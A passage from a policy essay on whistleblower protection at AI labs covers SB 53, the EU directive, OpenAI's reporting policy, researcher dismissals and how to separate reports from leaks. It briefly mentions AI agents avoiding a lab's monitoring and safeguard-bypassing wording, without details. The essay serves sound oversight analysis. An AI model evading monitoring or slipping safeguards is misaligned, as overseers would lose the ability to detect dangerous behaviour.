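On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. According to Constantin, they also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had told executives the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the release on schedule. If that is right, the two employees raised their concern internally, as OpenAI asks its staff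 to do, and it made no difference.

### What the law protects

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects certain employees who report that a developer has broken that law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

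The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors, and it may not protect an engineer who builds sales software but sees an alarming test result. California's older whistleblower law covers all employees, but only when they report something they reasonably believe to be illegal, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

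The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A worker can report internally or go straight to an authority. The directive also protects people who go public, but only if an earlier report brought no proper action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. It offers little protection to researchers in San Francisco.

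For someone who discloses confidential evidence of a serious danger, the main rules compare as follows.

| Who receives it | SB 53, for employees it covers | EU directive, for breaches of EU law | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Protected | Protected | Encouraged |
| A government authority | Protected, if federal or the state attorney general | Protected, if responsible for such breaches | Allowed without notice |
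| An outside safety group or a journalist | Not covered | Protected in limited circumstances | Misconduct if unauthorised |

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report dangers from AI or security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. Congress had not passed it by January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers. The bill will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

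Federal laws help in some cases. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, but in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that it doesn't protect those who tell only their employer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect staff at listed companies who report fraud against shareholders internally. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company went public. It could matter if a lab hid a safety problem from investors.

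These laws would have done little for the dismissed researchers. Aschenbrenner's memo concerned theft, which might not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, although Grassley's bill would cover it fairly clearly. In the 2026 case, SB 53 recognises neither METR nor Greenblatt as a recipient of protected disclosures. If the three did pass on model designs, the law probably wouldn't protect them. They would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI really dismissed them for warnings they gave their own managers.

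Federal trade secret law already offers a useful way to distinguish whistleblowers from spies. Since 2016, it has protected people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer could give her lawyer documents containing trade secrets for that purpose, but this rule would not protect her if she posted them online.

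### What a lab has reason to keep secret

In a post introducing its policy, OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and cites national security as a reason to forbid the latter. This is reasonable, but the two can overlap, as in the article about Astra. People outside the company have a strong interest in knowing whether a leading model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. But to explain why, a researcher might have to describe the new design, which a competitor could use to build its own powerful and poorly monitored models.

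Other safety information is dangerous in itself. A report that a model will help to design a pathogen may include the exact wording that gets past its safeguards. An account of how AI agents can avoid a lab's monitoring would help anyone who wants to misuse those agents. The public can learn that such a problem exists without the details, but an expert judging how serious it is may need them.

A well-meant disclosure can still be unsafe. An honest outside researcher may keep secrets on a phone that an intelligence agency can break into. RAND warned that a foreign agent can also pose as an ally to an employee who wants AI progress to slow down. Employees who joined a lab for its mission may be especially willing to trust such a person. Employees also make mistakes, particularly when compartments let them see only part of a project. Someone who finds an alarming test result may not know that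 another team has already fixed the problem.

A thief who gets caught can claim to be a whistleblower. A lab can't accept that claim automatically, because then anyone could avoid dismissal by filing a last-minute complaint. It can check whether the person took only what the complaint required and gave it only to someone who could act on it. Linwei Ding, who copied thousands of pages and pitched a company based on them, would fail both tests.

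### Can a trusted channel reduce leaks?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place whistleblower protection at the second level of their scale, among measures that match ordinary good practice. This protection can improve security because an employee who expects the lab to listen has less reason to go to a journalist, and a trusted channel can also bring in reports of suspicious behaviour by colleagues.

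People who don't trust official channels can end up leaking instead, as Edward Snowden did. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, had complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about a surveillance programme. He later spoke to a reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. Their case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Snowden has said that Drake's treatment influenced his decision to go to the press. The NSA disputes Snowden's claim that he raised his concerns internally first. His account of his own motives is weak evidence, but it fits what other employees do.

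In a 2011 survey by the Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, 18% of employees who reported misconduct took it outside their company, and 84% of those had reported it internally first. So only about 3% of those who reported misconduct started outside. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, assumes that AI staff will also usually report internally first, and concludes that internal systems have to work reliably.

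A fall in leaks doesn't prove that a lab has become safer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 employees develop a serious safety concern each year. If the internal channel satisfies half of them and one in ten of the others goes to the press, the lab has five leaks a year. A better channel that satisfies 90 of the 100 would reduce that to one. The lab could also get down to one leak by frightening staff, so that only one in 50 dissatisfied employees goes to the press. But it would then have 50 unresolved concerns instead of ten, and some of those might be about real dangers.

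The best statistical evidence for internal reporting channels is indirect. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies and found that companies whose staff made more use of the internal system faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This may be because the companies fixed problems early, or because well-run companies get both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The study measured lawsuits and settlements, not stolen or leaked secrets, so it supports the case for a channel but doesn't show how much one would protect a lab.

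Some lawyers advise whistleblowers to avoid internal channels. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues on retaliation cases against companies under federal law, in which more than 90% of whistleblowers had reported internally. But if about 97% of people who report anything start inside the company, most victims of retaliation will be internal whistleblowers even if reporting inside is no riskier than going outside. Still, AIWI is right that a company's promise not to retaliate may be hard to enforce in court, so staff have good reason to see a lawyer before they report something serious.

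### Separating reports from leaks

A lab can distinguish reports from leaks much more clearly by deciding in advance who may receive what information. The policy OpenAI (2026) published in January does part of this. Staff can raise concerns with their managers, the compliance team or an anonymous line, or take them to any government body authorised to receive them. The company aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

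The policy is less helpful about independent safety groups, which were central to the October dispute. OpenAI could name a few organisations that any employee may approach, provide an encrypted channel that keeps a record, and list what staff must leave out. The embedded assessors it announced in November, including METR, would be obvious choices, because a worried researcher could show them a design on OpenAI's premises without sending it anywhere. Staff would still need a way to reach them without a manager's permission.

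An employee can sometimes get outside advice without revealing anything confidential. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts. A researcher might ask whether a certain kind of monitoring failure would be dangerous in general, without naming the lab or the model. The answer helps the researcher decide whether to pursue the concern, but an expert who hasn't seen the evidence can't confirm that the danger is real.

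Whoever investigates a report should not work for the people it concerns. At OpenAI, the compliance team checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case. For safety concerns, the team instead consults experts, may pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, and may conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. That makes sense for a scientific disagreement, but it would be inadequate if executives had ignored a warning in order to meet a release date.

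AIWI found OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive from any leading lab, but noted that it offers no appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The policy also omits some duties under SB 53, such as monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly briefings for directors. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but an employee with a concern could not tell that from the policy.

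The same independence would help when a lab suspects a safety researcher of leaking. The security team could collect the evidence, and someone who answers to the board could hear the researcher's side and then decide whether the evidence justified dismissal. Korbak and colleagues say they heard rumours linking them to a board-level memo that nobody had asked them about. An independent reviewer could have asked them about it before the company made its decision.

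Searches of personal phones need particular care because a phone may contain messages to a lawyer or a regulator, or the names of colleagues who have raised concerns. California generally forbids employers to ask for access to employees' personal accounts and messages, but makes an exception for material reasonably relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A lab could have an outside lawyer search the phone for the secret thought to be stolen and pass on nothing else. This would slow the investigation, which matters if a thief is about to leave the country.

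None of this works unless staff know the rules. For *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked five AI companies about their policies. OpenAI linked to a public policy, xAI and Anthropic had private ones, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic has since published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety commitments. Publishing a policy adds little security risk, because knowing how to file a complaint is of almost no use to a spy.

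The hardest case is an employee who has tried every approved channel and still believes that the public is in danger. OpenAI already accepts the EU's conditions for disclosing concerns publicly where the law requires it to, and could extend them to its American staff without waiting for Congress. Employees would then sometimes misjudge whether the conditions were met and reveal something valuable or dangerous. But if OpenAI doesn't extend them, an employee in San Francisco who is right about an imminent danger may have to choose between keeping quiet and risking a lawsuit and the loss of her job and stock.
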